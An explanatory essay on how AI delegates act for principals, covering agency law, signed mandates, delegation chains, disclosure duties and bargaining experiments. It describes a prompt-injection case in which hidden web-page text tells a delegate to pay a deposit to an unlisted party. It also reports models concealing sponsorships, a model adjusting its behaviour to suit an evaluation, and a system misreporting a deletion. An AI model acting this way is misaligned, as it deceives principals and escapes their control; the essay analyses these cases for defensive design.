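# Rules for AI delegates on disclosure, verification, pause and appeal

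## What AI delegates are and why their dealings need rules

An AI delegate is an AI system that deals with others in the name of a person or organisation, called its principal, within the authority the principal has granted. It may negotiate a price, place an order, file a form or cast a vote. Most of the literature calls these systems "AI agents", but "agent" is also an old legal word for a person who acts for someone else, and the software fits that role badly. Calling the software a delegate and keeping "agent" for the legal role is clearer.

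A delegate acts for its principal, whereas an adviser only recommends. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested both in an online experiment in which 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three. In each game the players had one kind of AI help: an Advisor that volunteered recommendations, a Coach that commented on the player's own ideas, or a Delegate that bargained in the player's place. Players with an Advisor or a Coach still make every move themselves, but when a player uses a Delegate, the others face software and may accept its offer before its principal has seen it.

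This effect on other people distinguishes a delegate from an adviser. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper on agency law submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, gives the example of a chatbot that looks up the cheapest flight. The chatbot is an adviser because its actions affect only the user. A system that buys the ticket is a delegate. Many products fall between the two. For example, an assistant that negotiates a discount, fills the basket and then waits for the user to click acts as a delegate when it bargains, but leaves the commitment to buy to the user.

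### The parties to a deal

In an invented example, Maria is moving flat and tells her delegate to book a removal firm. It can spend up to £1,200 in total, including insurance, and its authority lapses after seven days. The removal firm's own delegate quotes prices and accepts bookings, and the two delegates agree on the van, the date and the price. Insurance is a different trade, so Maria's delegate passes that part of the job, with part of its authority, to a sub-delegate, which is another company's AI system for buying household goods insurance. The sequence from Maria to her delegate to the sub-delegate is called a delegation chain.

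Maria is the principal. The removal firm is her counterparty, and so is the delegate through which it deals. The company that runs Maria's delegate, and can change or stop it, is the operator. The firm's delegate and the sub-delegate have operators too, so a £1,200 job can involve three companies with which Maria has never knowingly dealt. An affected third party is someone who bears a cost of the deal without taking part in it, such as the neighbour whose parking space the van blocks at seven in the morning. (Lawyers often use "third party" for the counterparty, which causes confusion.)

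People can easily mistake whose delegate they are talking to. *Agents Aren't Agents* gives the example of a traveller who tells an airline's own AI system to book a flight for under $300. However helpful the system is, it belongs to the airline, and the traveller is the other party to the deal.

### Two hopes

People want delegates because bargaining takes time and effort, which is enough to prevent many deals that would leave everyone better off. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, imagines AI systems as "faithful representatives" that find partners, negotiate terms and check the results.

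The more cautious one comes from design sketches for tools that help groups reach agreements, which Forethought's Owen Cotton-Barratt published in April 2026 with Oly Sourbut, Lizka Vaintrob and Rose Hadshar. In their sketch of automated negotiation, the delegate first reads the relevant documents and asks its principal about anything still unclear. It then negotiates through a neutral mediating system run by a trusted outsider. The mediator hears each side in confidence, looks for a deal that both would think well of, and proposes it to the delegates. Each delegate takes the proposal back to its principal and explains the trade-offs. It checks back sooner if something important comes up and it cannot predict what the principal would want. The principal still decides whether to accept, so this delegate has no authority to commit to a deal.

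The paper concedes that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation does not yet exist, and that nobody has solved how to make a system serve a person's real interests when flattery would please them more. There is also a theoretical obstacle. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private, and either might value the item more, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. If Maria would pay £1,200 and the firm would accept £900, each can get a better price by pretending to be less flexible, but sometimes the pretence prevents a deal. A good mediator can reduce these losses but not eliminate them.

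Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* is far more ambitious. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Its title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could settle matters without a regulator. In practice, the cost of finding everyone affected, agreeing a price and enforcing it usually exceeds what the deal is worth. Krier thinks personal delegates could cut that cost to almost nothing. In one example, the delegate of a family with an asthmatic child would broadcast a price for diesel trucks entering the street. A delivery truck's delegate would compare this "clean air fee" with the cost of another route, then either pay or reroute the truck. For a neighbour in labour on her way to hospital, the price would fall to zero or below.

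Krier's answers to objections reintroduce rules. Someone must first decide whether the family has a right to clean air or the truck has a right to the road. That choice affects who ends up richer, and therefore what each side can afford to bid. Krier leaves it to existing law and democratic politics. There must also be a court in case the trucking company agrees to the fee and then refuses to pay. The bargaining therefore depends completely on the state, even though Krier's state is smaller than today's, a "framework guarantor" that has given up planning.

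Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect delegates to reduce the cost of searching and contracting, but also to add congestion and make prices harder to interpret. They treat the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question. Congestion can arise because, once requesting a quote takes no effort, every delegate in the city can request one from every removal firm.

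### When the delegate's interests are not the principal's

Both proposals assume that the delegate does what its principal wants. Economists have studied for decades the worry that people acting for others may not, which they call the principal-agent problem. It arises when someone acts for another, has interests of their own, and knows or does things that the principal cannot see. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, trace it to incomplete contracts and unequal information, which lead to adverse selection and moral hazard. Adverse selection occurs before hiring, when the principal cannot tell good agents from bad ones, and moral hazard occurs afterwards, when an unwatched agent takes less care or serves itself.

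Unlike a human agent, an AI delegate has no personal financial interests. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) think that most present systems have no hidden agenda either, though they add that a system can still pursue a badly specified goal, and that models in controlled tests have adjusted their behaviour to suit an evaluation. The more ordinary danger is that a delegate may serve the aims of developers, platforms and advertisers alongside its user's, without the user's knowledge. Stocker and Lehr call these parties "shadow principals".

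Suppose two removal firms would do Maria's job equally well. One charges £900, and the other charges £1,100 and pays the operator a 10 per cent commission. If the delegate books the more expensive firm, Maria loses £200, the operator gains £110, and the booking is still well within her limit. The limit caps her loss but doesn't help her notice it. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, cites a 2026 test by Wu and colleagues of 23 language models in commercial recommendation. Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship.

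Tomašev and colleagues warn that a delegate will usually carry out any instruction that breaks no explicit rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass unquestioned down a chain of delegates. Suppose Maria cares most about her piano, but her delegate asks a sub-delegate only for the cheapest household cover. The sub-delegate may follow that instruction exactly and buy a policy that excludes pianos.

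Even a perfectly loyal delegate can be outmatched by a better one. Stocker and Lehr ask whose bots will be better, and fear an arms race that favours whoever has more computing power, data and skill. A removal firm that negotiates every day has more reason to invest in its delegate than Maria, who moves once in five years.

### What agency law offers

Courts dealt with unfaithful representatives long before software existed. Agency law governs how one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal). Its standard American summary is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), and English law uses much the same ideas. Cheong and colleagues say the relationship arises when the principal shows that the agent is to act on their behalf, the agent consents, and the principal keeps a right of control.

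The next legal question is what the agent had authority to do. An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done towards it. It has apparent authority to do what the counterparty reasonably believes it may do, if that belief comes from the principal's words or conduct. If Maria used a human representative and led the removal firm to reasonably believe that this person could agree to £1,500, a court might hold her to that price despite her private limit of £1,200. The representative's own claims would not be enough. Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. If Maria dismissed the representative on the third day and told nobody, a firm already dealing with that person might still be entitled to rely on the old arrangement. A mandate, meaning a signed and machine-readable statement of a delegate's powers,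 narrows the gap between actual and apparent authority because the counterparty can read the limit.

An agent also owes the principal duties of loyalty, candour, care and obedience. Loyalty means acting for the principal's benefit, without taking secret commissions or serving the other side. Candour, which the Restatement treats as a duty to provide information, means telling the principal the facts they would want to know. The principal's right of control includes giving new instructions partway through a task and ending the agent's authority.

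Software fits this scheme imperfectly, first of all because nobody can sue it. Cheong and colleagues argue that human agents stay loyal partly because they could lose money, reputation or freedom, and that agency law relies on this self-interest for enforcement. An AI delegate has none of these to lose. It cannot hold property or forfeit a licence, so any penalty has to fall on a person or a company.

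The operator, the obvious candidate, is a third party with its own interests. Its standing instructions take priority over the user's, so Maria shares her right of control with it from the first day. Some of this is desirable, because a delegate that always obeyed her would help her defraud the insurer if she asked. But the same power lets the operator favour a commercial partner. *Agents Aren't Agents* also points out that providers often use their terms of service to cap their liability and push disputes into arbitration.

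The duty of candour raises a different difficulty, because it presupposes an agent that knows what it has done. Cheong and colleagues describe a case, which Shapira and colleagues documented in 2026, in which an AI system told a researcher it had deleted certain names. It had removed them from its memory file, but they were still present in the running session. Calling this a lie seems wrong, because the system did not grasp the difference.

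Cheong and colleagues conclude that AI systems are not ready to be legal agents. That seems right for the software itself, but it is a weaker reason for setting agency law aside. A court could treat the operator as the agent and the software as the means it uses to do the work. *Agents Aren't Agents* finds this the only plausible reading for a company that sells representation as a service. A court could also treat the delegate as Maria's tool, so that its offer is her offer. That would protect the removal firm but leave Maria without anyone who owes her loyalty.

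### Rules in protocols and rules in law

Some rules for delegates already exist as technical protocols, which are shared specifications of the messages delegates exchange and what each message commits them to. Four protocols are especially relevant to a booking like Maria's.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI systems to tools, data and services. Its current specification is dated 28 July 2026, and its maintainers aim to release the next version on 30 March 2027. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets AI systems from different makers find one another, hand over tasks and exchange results, and reached its first stable version, 1.0, in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) gives merchants and payment firms signed evidence of what a user has authorised. It is at version 0.2, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry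 standards body, now hosts its development. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) gives businesses and buying software a common language for a purchase, from catalogue search to checkout and delivery. Shopify storefronts support its 25 August 2026 version.

Software enforces a protocol's rules mainly by rejecting requests that break them. If Maria has signed a payment authority for up to £1,200, software that enforces the limit will reject a request for £1,350, and nobody has to argue about what she meant. This is fast and takes little effort, but it works only for conditions a machine can check. For example, Universal Commerce Protocol's *Core Concepts* says that a business declares its features under names tied to web domains, and that buying software must reject a feature whose technical definition comes from a different domain. The document also says that passing this check proves who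 controls the name, but not that they deserve trust.

Contract and law can settle questions that a protocol cannot, such as whether the delegate was loyal or whether an extra £200 for stairs was reasonable. But the process is slow, usually comes after the damage, and works only if the injured person can find someone to hold responsible. A protocol constrains the systems that implement it, and a contract mainly binds the people who agreed to it. Maria's neighbour has neither implemented a protocol nor agreed to a contract, so a complaint about the blocked parking space has to rest on the general law.

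In practice, each kind of rule depends on the other. A "must" in a specification has little force until software checks for compliance or a contract makes compliance a condition of doing business. A court can do little for Maria without a reliable record of what her delegate was authorized to do and what it agreed to.

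## How a delegate proves whom it acts for and what it may do

Before accepting a booking from Maria's delegate, the removal firm needs to find out who is asking (authentication) and what that party may do (authorization). In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) want a counterparty to be able to confirm that it is dealing with an AI system, that the system acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action.

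Most of this proof relies on digital signatures. Maria's phone holds a private key, a secret number it uses to sign documents. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that the signature was made with Maria's key and that nobody has altered the document since. The signature doesn't show that Maria read the document carefully.

### Maria's mandate

Maria's mandate needs nine fields. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* has a format for most of them, and South and colleagues supply one that it lacks.

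| Field | Maria's entry | Existing equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Maria's public key and signature | Signature by the user, or by the operator on the user's behalf (AP2) |
| Delegate | Her delegate's public key | Compulsory if the user will be absent (AP2) |
| Task | Move the contents of a two-bedroom flat on 19 December, and insure them | List of acceptable items (AP2), which suits shoes better than removals |
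| Payees | Five named removal firms and three named insurers | Allowed payees (AP2) |
| Limit | £1,200 in total | Amount range for one payment, budget for several (AP2) |
| Payment method | One debit card | Allowed payment instruments (AP2) |
| Start and expiry | 9:00 on 7 December 2026 to 9:00 on 14 December | Issue and expiry times (AP2) |
| Passing authority on | Insurance only | None in AP2 version 0.2 |
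| Cancellation | A web address that shows whether Maria has revoked the mandate | Revocation address (South and colleagues) |

Programs can misread even a simple field such as a spending limit. AP2's amount range takes whole pence, so Maria's £1,200 limit is written as 120000. But the documentation's example for that field has a maximum of 100.50, and its example budget is 1000.00. If one program writes the limit in pence and another reads it in pounds, Maria has authorised £120,000.

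AP2 recommends the shortest lifetime for a mandate that still lets the delegate finish, and its sample mandates last one hour. Maria's lasts a week, which gives a thief more time to misuse it, but removal firms may need a few days to quote.

### From request to booking

Suppose the two delegates agree on £950 for the van. The booking then follows these steps, which simplify AP2's procedure and add a signature from the operator.

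1. Maria's delegate drafts the mandate. A screen that runs on ordinary code, with no language model behind it, shows her the fields. She approves them with her face or fingerprint, and her key signs.
2. The firm signs the final order. The delegate then signs a second mandate, for this order alone. It contains a hash of the order and a hash of Maria's original mandate. (A hash is a short fingerprint of a text, which changes if anyone changes the text.)
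3. The operator signs the web request that carries these documents. Web Bot Auth, a scheme for signed traffic, lets the firm check this signature against the operator's registered public key.
4. The firm checks Maria's signature on the original mandate, and checks that the delegate's key named there signed the second one. Someone who has copied the mandate but doesn't have the delegate's private key fails at this point.
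5. The firm compares the order with the mandate. A removal is within the task, the firm is on Maria's list, £950 is below £1,200, the mandate has not expired, and the cancellation address shows no revocation.
6. The firm applies any limits of its own, such as telephoning the customer about unusually large orders. It then books the van and returns a signed receipt, or refuses and gives a reason.

In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for senior managers from the consultancy Public Digital, Loosemore (2026) recommends a similar sequence and advises services to run it on every consequential request. A check at login is not enough, because Maria may have cancelled the mandate since. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation (an industry body), Bucci and Lu add that a system should refuse a request if it cannot complete a check,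 even if the cause is only a network failure. They concede that no design can rule out the principal revoking the authority at the moment the delegate uses it. Someone has to decide in advance whether an order placed at that moment stands.

Step 5 creates a commercial problem. If the firm can read Maria's limit, its delegate knows that it could have asked for £1,200. AP2 deals with this by splitting the mandate in two. The firm receives the part that lists acceptable goods and sellers, and the companies that handle the payment receive the part with the spending limit. They check the amount, and the firm learns only that they have approved it. However, AP2 allows the firm to process its own payments, in which case it receives both parts.

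### What each credential proves

South and colleagues build their scheme on two established web standards. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one service limited access to another. In their example, a traveller lets an online calendar read an itinerary held by an airline. OpenID Connect adds an ID token, a signed statement from a login provider such as Google about the person who has logged in.

In their scheme, Maria logs in to her provider, registers her delegate there and issues a delegation token. The firm can then check three linked tokens:

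- The user ID token shows that someone logged in to Maria's account. It doesn't show that the account holder is really called Maria, unless the provider has checked her documents.
- The agent-ID token identifies the delegate and may describe its abilities and limitations. The description is only as reliable as the company that wrote it.
- The delegation token carries Maria's signature, the scope and expiry of her grant, and references to the other tokens. It shows that she gave these powers to this delegate, but not that the delegate has understood what she wants.

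At present, many delegates simply log in as their user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and recommends "on-behalf-of" tokens, which name both the user and the delegate, so that the service's records show who did what.

OAuth fits delegates imperfectly because, according to *AI Identity* (2026), it assumes that a person is present to consent and that authority passes only once, from one client to one service. An extension called CIBA eases the first problem by letting Maria use her phone to approve a request that began on another device. South and colleagues warn of a privacy risk, since a login provider could follow a delegate from service to service and build a profile of its user that would show, for example, that Maria is moving.

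Decentralised identifiers avoid this dependence on one provider. A decentralised identifier is an address that its owner creates from a public key, and it leads to a document listing the owner's keys. A verifiable credential is a signed claim about that owner. For example, a trade association could certify that an operator carries liability insurance. The operator's delegate would show the credential to the removal firm, which would check the association's signature without contacting a login provider. The delegate can also reveal some claims and withhold others. South and colleagues think the drawback is practical, because credential systems need extra work to handle renewal and revocation at scale, while OpenID Connect already has well-tested software for renewing and revoking tokens. They favour combining the two approaches.

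A decentralised identifier by itself proves little more than control of a key. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, assume that attackers can register valid identifiers at negligible cost, so a thousand apparently separate delegates may belong to one fraudster. An operator can also build a good reputation under one identifier and then swap the model behind it for a malicious one. They propose tying the identifier to a fingerprint of the model and comparing the delegate's behaviour with its past record. That should make a secret swap harder, but operators also update models for honest reasons, and each update would need a new fingerprint.

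What an AP2 mandate proves depends on who signed it. In one arrangement, Maria signs with a credential from an issuer that the firm trusts, perhaps her bank. In the other, the operator signs for her. The signature then proves only that the operator vouches for Maria's consent, and every firm has to decide which operators to believe. The second arrangement is simpler to set up, but the operator may be earning commission on the sale it vouches for.

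### How authority shrinks along a chain

After booking the van, Maria's delegate hands the insurance task to a sub-delegate. It should pass on only the authority needed for that task, which doesn't include the power to book vans. Security engineers call this narrowing of authority at each handover "attenuation".

The authority at the end of a delegation chain is the intersection of every grant above it. An action is in scope only if every grant includes it, the spending limit is the lowest in the chain, and the expiry is the earliest. For a chain of n grants, with scopes S, limits L and expiry times T:

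S = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ

L = min(L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ)

T = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

Maria has £250 left of her £1,200 after the £950 for the van. Her delegate gives the sub-delegate £150 and three days. Suppose the sub-delegate then hires a purchasing service and carelessly grants it more money or time than the sub-delegate has.

| Grant | Scope | Limit | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria to her delegate | Removal and household goods insurance | £250 remaining | 14 December |
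| Her delegate to the sub-delegate | Household goods insurance | £150 | 10 December |
| The sub-delegate to the purchasing service | Household goods and travel insurance | £300 | 31 December |
| What the purchasing service may actually do | Household goods insurance | £150 | 10 December |

The careless grant adds no authority, because nobody can pass on what they don't have. But an insurer that reads only the last grant will accept an order for £300. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the login standard, therefore requires systems to validate the entire chain and ensure that no step grants more authority than the delegator has.

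The rule of the lowest limit also fails to cap combined spending. If Maria's delegate gives £150 to each of three insurance sub-delegates and asks them to compete, each could stay within its limit while together they spend £450, although only £250 remains. Somebody has to keep a running total, as AP2's budget field requires, and a payment company that sees all the purchases is the natural choice. Maria could instead divide the money at the start by signing one mandate for £1,050 and another for £150. She would lose some flexibility, but spending would stay within the total without anyone having to track it.

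Capability tokens enforce attenuation with cryptography. A capability token is a pass that carries its own restrictions, and whoever holds it can add restrictions but cannot remove any. Tomašev and colleagues propose building such tokens for delegates on Macaroons and Biscuits, two existing formats. A Macaroon works roughly like this. Maria's payment company creates a token and uses a secret key, K, to compute a seal for it with a keyed hash, H. Each new restriction produces a new seal from the old one:

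seal₀ = H(K, token)

seal₁ = H(seal₀, "at most £1,200, before 14 December")

seal₂ = H(seal₁, "household goods insurance only, at most £150, before 10 December")

Maria's delegate gives the sub-delegate the token, the text of both restrictions and seal₂, but keeps seal₁. The sub-delegate can add a further restriction by computing seal₃. It would need seal₁ to delete the £150 limit, and nobody can feasibly work backwards through the hash to find it. When the token comes back with a payment request, the payment company recomputes the seals from K, compares the last one with the token's seal and tests the request against each restriction. A Macaroon suits a payment company that checks its own tokens. Biscuits use public-key signatures, so an insurer without the secret key could also check them.

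Few of these tools are in general use. *AI Identity* found in April 2026 that no widely deployed token format carried a delegation chain that others could verify cryptographically. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* says that one delegate could in principle pass a mandate to another, but leaves this out of scope. For now, the simplest option for Maria would be to sign a separate £150 mandate that names the sub-delegate's key, though this would become tedious with ten delegates rather than two.

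MCP, the protocol that connects AI systems to tools, has a similar weakness. In February 2026 Tomašev and colleagues called its access "binary", meaning that a caller with access to a tool can use all of it. They found no built-in way, for instance, to let a delegate read certain files but not change them, and no support for long chains of delegation.

The July 2026 revision has improved matters only a little. The maintainers' announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), promises closer alignment with OAuth and OpenID Connect. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the revision clarifies "step-up" authorization, in which a system asks for more permissions partway through a task and should keep those it had already requested. This helps with long tasks, but it expands the system's authority, while attenuation means reducing it. Descope, a company that sells login software, concludes that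 authorization "remains mostly the same". Individual tool providers can offer narrower permissions through OAuth, so "binary" no longer describes every MCP service. The criticism about delegation chains still appears to be valid.

### Valid credentials and wrong actions

A delegate can pass all of these checks and still do something harmful. The classic case is the confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its own legitimate powers. In the example that the computer scientist Norm Hardy described in 1988, a compiler, which turns source code into runnable software, had permission to write to a protected directory. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

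Delegates are easier to trick than compilers because they take instructions in ordinary language. For example, a removal firm's web page might contain hidden text telling AI systems to pay a £400 deposit to a "partner company", a trick known as prompt injection. If Maria's delegate follows that instruction, the payment request carries her real mandate and the delegate's real signature.

AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model in the transaction as a potential attacker. Ordinary code has to do the checking, and here it would refuse the deposit because the partner is not on Maria's list of payees. But the list doesn't help if the hidden text persuades the delegate to choose a listed firm at £1,150 over a better one at £900. Under AP2, a hijacked delegate can cost Maria no more than the limit she signed for, which is a good reason to set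 that limit close to the price she expects to pay.

*Agentic JWT* (2025) describes a method meant to catch more of these cases by tying every action to an intention that the user has registered and to a step in an approved workflow. In a test on a service with several AI systems, the prototype blocked all the threat requests, and its check for one component impersonating another took less than two milliseconds. That result is weak evidence that the method would stop attacks its designers did not foresee. The method also requires somebody to approve the workflow in advance, which is easier for a company's routine invoices than for an open-ended negotiation. For high-stakes work, Tomašev and colleagues would grant permission only when the delegate needs it and only for the immediate task, with a person's approval where appropriate.

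A delegate can also go wrong without any attacker. The policy that leaves out Maria's piano would satisfy every field of her mandate if it cost £90 and came from one of her three insurers. Bucci and Lu trace such cases to credentials, which record that a system may perform a class of actions but leave out much of the purpose and context behind the grant.

Writing better rules helps up to a point. South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources, such as files and accounts, from limits on tasks. Ordinary software can enforce a resource limit such as "Pay only these three insurers", but no access-control system can interpret "properly" in a task such as "Insure my belongings properly". They suggest that people write their wishes in ordinary language, that a language model translate these into machine-readable rules, and that the person review the rules before they take effect. They admit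 that reviewers will miss some errors, particularly in long sets of rules, and that people who receive too many approval requests start approving them without reading them.

AP2 partly addresses this problem at the point of sale. A merchant that is unsure whether an order matches the mandate can return an error that brings the user back to decide. The insurer could use this error to ask whether Maria owns anything unusually valuable, but the insurer has little commercial reason to delay a sale.

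### Delegates that carry no credential

Every mechanism described so far depends on the delegate presenting something to check, and many delegates won't. If Maria logs in to the removal firm's website and lets a delegate operate her browser, the firm may receive the same cookies, account details and device signals as it would from Maria herself. Loosemore advises services to treat a valid session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a person is clicking.

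One response is to try to detect the software. Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, tested two ways of telling AI agents from other visitors. The first is a challenge that a language model can solve by reading a short story, but that a simple script should fail. The service fills a story template with random names and facts, asks a question about it, and computes the correct answer directly from the facts. Eight models answered 96.5 per cent of the challenges correctly, using 1,647 tokens (the fragments of text that models process) on average. The second method classifies visitors by their behaviour. In a study of 720 visits to shopping sites by twelve people, six scripted bots and three AI agents, four classifiers were right 95.8 per cent of the time on average.

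Xu and Li's tests look promising for their intended purpose, which is to keep cheap scripts from flooding services meant for AI agents. They are much less useful to the removal firm. At 95.8 per cent accuracy, the firm would misjudge about 42 visitors in every thousand, and twelve people doing three shopping tasks are a small sample for predicting how the public behaves. A script could also pass by sending only the challenge question to a language model. The main problem is that the firm would learn from a correct result that software is present, but not whether Maria sent it or what she allowed it to do. Xu and Li point out that signed traffic authenticates an operator's claimed identity but does not show that a language model is taking part.

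Loosemore proposes limiting the action itself, whoever appears to be performing it. The removal firm might accept bookings of up to £500 from any logged-in customer, ask for fresh confirmation above that, send a receipt every time and allow free cancellation for a day. The same limits would apply to a hijacked delegate, a thief with Maria's password and Maria in a hurry, so the firm would not need to know which of them it was dealing with.

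If the confirmation is a code sent by text, a delegate that can read Maria's messages could approve its own request. A fingerprint or face check on a separate device is safer. The limits also inconvenience customers who have never used a delegate. But if the firm limits only declared delegates, operators will have a reason to stop declaring them and use the ordinary login instead.

Loosemore thinks early payment schemes show that signed instructions, restricted means of payment and proper records can work together, but doesn't know whether the approach will work for benefits, health, housing or complaints. A spending cap is easy to state in pounds, but it is harder to set an equivalent limit for a delegate that fills in a housing application, where one wrong answer could lose the applicant a home.

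## What a delegate must disclose and what it may keep private

The simplest way for a removal firm to learn that it is dealing with software is for the delegate to say so. A counterparty such as the firm needs to know enough to decide whether to deal. The principal needs to know about anything that could influence the delegate's choices, especially money. An overseer, such as a regulator investigating a complaint, needs to be able to reconstruct what happened. Telling everyone everything would harm Maria, because the firm would learn the most she is willing to pay.

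| Recipient | What Maria's delegate should disclose | What it may keep private |
|---|---|---|
| The removal firm | That it is an AI system, whom it acts for, who operates it and what it can commit to | Maria's £1,200 limit, her bank balance and her reasons for moving |
| Maria | Any commission the operator earns, the quotes it rejected and the tasks it passed on | Information about the operator's other customers |
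| An overseer | The mandate, the record of the booking and a report of any serious incident | Conversations that have nothing to do with the matter |

The same fact can be private in one deal and not in another. The removal firm needs to know about Maria's piano because it has to carry it, but the payment company doesn't. If an insurer asks about valuable belongings, her sub-delegate answers for her, and British law requires her to take reasonable care that the answer is correct.

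### Telling people that they face an AI

The European Union has required this first disclosure by law since 2 August 2026. Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. A provider is a company that puts an AI system on the market, or into service, under its own name. For Maria's delegate, that is normally the operator, and Maria has no duty of her own under this rule. A provider that breaks it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower if the provider is a small company.

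A purely British booking would normally fall outside the Act. But suppose Maria's operator also sells its service in France, and one of the five firms on her list is in Calais. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit the duty to AI systems intended to interact directly with natural persons. The duty therefore applies if a dispatcher in Calais answers the messages, but not if Maria's delegate exchanges quotes only with the firm's delegate and the messages aren't meant for any human reader.

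The operator often cannot know in advance whether its delegate will deal with a person or another machine, and the firm's delegate may hand an awkward booking to a person halfway through. The Commission says a provider who cannot reliably tell should build the delegate to identify itself wherever it is "reasonably likely" to meet a person. The easiest way to comply is to declare the delegate in every conversation, since an unnecessary declaration to another machine has almost no downside.

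The declaration must come no later than the first interaction, in a form that the person will notice. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is the word "assistant" or a mark that only machines can read. The signed web request that identifies Maria's operator to the firm's server would therefore not be enough on its own, because the dispatcher never sees it. The delegate must also disclose what it is whenever somebody asks. Providers may skip the notice if it is obvious that the person is dealing with an AI, but the Commission limits this exception to cases that leave "almost no doubt".

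The guidelines go further than Article 50(1), which mentions only disclosing that a delegate is an AI system. They also call for the delegate to disclose the person it acts for because, the Commission says, people need to know who delegated the authority and who is accountable. That is sensible, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. An operator could argue that it need not name Maria, or that "a private customer" is enough.

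### Principals who stay hidden

Agency law rarely requires an agent to name the principal, but an agent who doesn't risks being personally liable on the contract. Suppose Maria uses a human representative. If the representative tells the removal firm that she is acting for Maria, the contract is between Maria and the firm, and the representative is normally not a party to it. If she mentions a client but gives no name, the American *Restatement* calls Maria an "unidentified" principal, and the representative is normally bound by the contract as well. If she lets the firm believe that she is booking for herself, Maria is an "undisclosed" principal, and the firm can demand its £950 from the representative, the only person it knew about.

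People can have good reasons to keep their identity private when they act through an agent. A developer buying twenty plots of land for a hospital may use agents so that the last owner to sell cannot demand an exorbitant price. The law tolerates this kind of silence more readily than a lie. Under the *Restatement*, the other side can cancel a contract if the agent falsely denied acting for anyone and knew that the other side would have refused to deal with the principal.

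These rules work because a human agent has money to lose. If the agent is an AI delegate, the firm cannot recover its losses from it. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, call this the "disclosure problem". They argue that computer scientists usually consider only the software and the person instructing it, and overlook the third party who must decide whether that person can pay. One of their examples is a bot that books restaurant tables and resells the reservations. If nobody turns up, the restaurant has no customer to charge and can only look for the bot's developer. A restaurant might want to refuse such bots but accept a delegate booking for a regular customer. To do that, it needs to know whom each one represents.

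Riedl and Desai think that existing payment systems already solve much of this problem. A shop's ordering software asks for a name and a card, and a bank vouches for the payment. That is convincing for the moment of payment, but not for the days before, when Maria's delegate could reserve the same Saturday with three firms and then drop two. Riedl and Desai recognise that a principal can tell her delegate to hide or lie about who she is while it negotiates, and they want developers to train models to treat disclosure as part of honesty. Training could make such lies rarer, but the firm still couldn't check any particular claim. A signed mandate would let it check, so a firm should ask for one before it reserves a van.

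The firm doesn't always need Maria's name. If the operator agreed to pay for any booking its customer abandoned, the firm would have roughly the protection the law gives it when it deals with an unidentified principal's agent. Maria could then stay anonymous until the van arrived.

### What disclosure costs

Declaring an AI delegate may get its principal a worse deal. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, recruited 2,234 people in the United States for an online game. Groups of three had two minutes to divide 12 points, and any two players could agree on a split that left the third with nothing. Each group played ten rounds, one of which determined the players' bonuses. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but every player was human and none knew their own label, so the experiment isolated the label's effect on other people.

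In groups that contained both labels, "AI" players earned an average of £0.725 a round and "Human" players £0.879, a gap of about 18 per cent. "AI" players took part in slightly fewer agreements (83.5 per cent of rounds against 88.2), but about 71 per cent of the gap came from worse terms in the agreements they joined. The bias was already present in the opening offers. When "Human" players faced one opponent with each label, they initially offered the "Human" an average of 3.3 points and the "AI" 2.4.

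Some groups read that the AI players acted independently, and others that they acted for a human. The gap was £0.160 a round when the AI players were described as independent and £0.148 when they were described as acting for a human. The experiment could not quite rule out that describing them as acting for a human had a modest benefit, but there was little sign that people treat a delegate better because somebody's money is at stake.

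Suppose Maria would pay up to £1,200 and the firm would accept as little as £900. An even split of the £300 difference gives her £150, and 18 per cent of that is £27. A firm that works from a price list might not penalise her at all.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how much the label matters. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) summarises a study in which 3,552 people played classic economic games, and those who knew that their opponent was a language model showed less trust, fairness and cooperation. But *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that labelling one group member as AI changed people's contributions to a group by less than 5 per cent of the money they started with. The players in that experiment saw only anonymous group totals, so they could not single out the AI, but Maria's delegate can be singled out when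 it asks for a quote.

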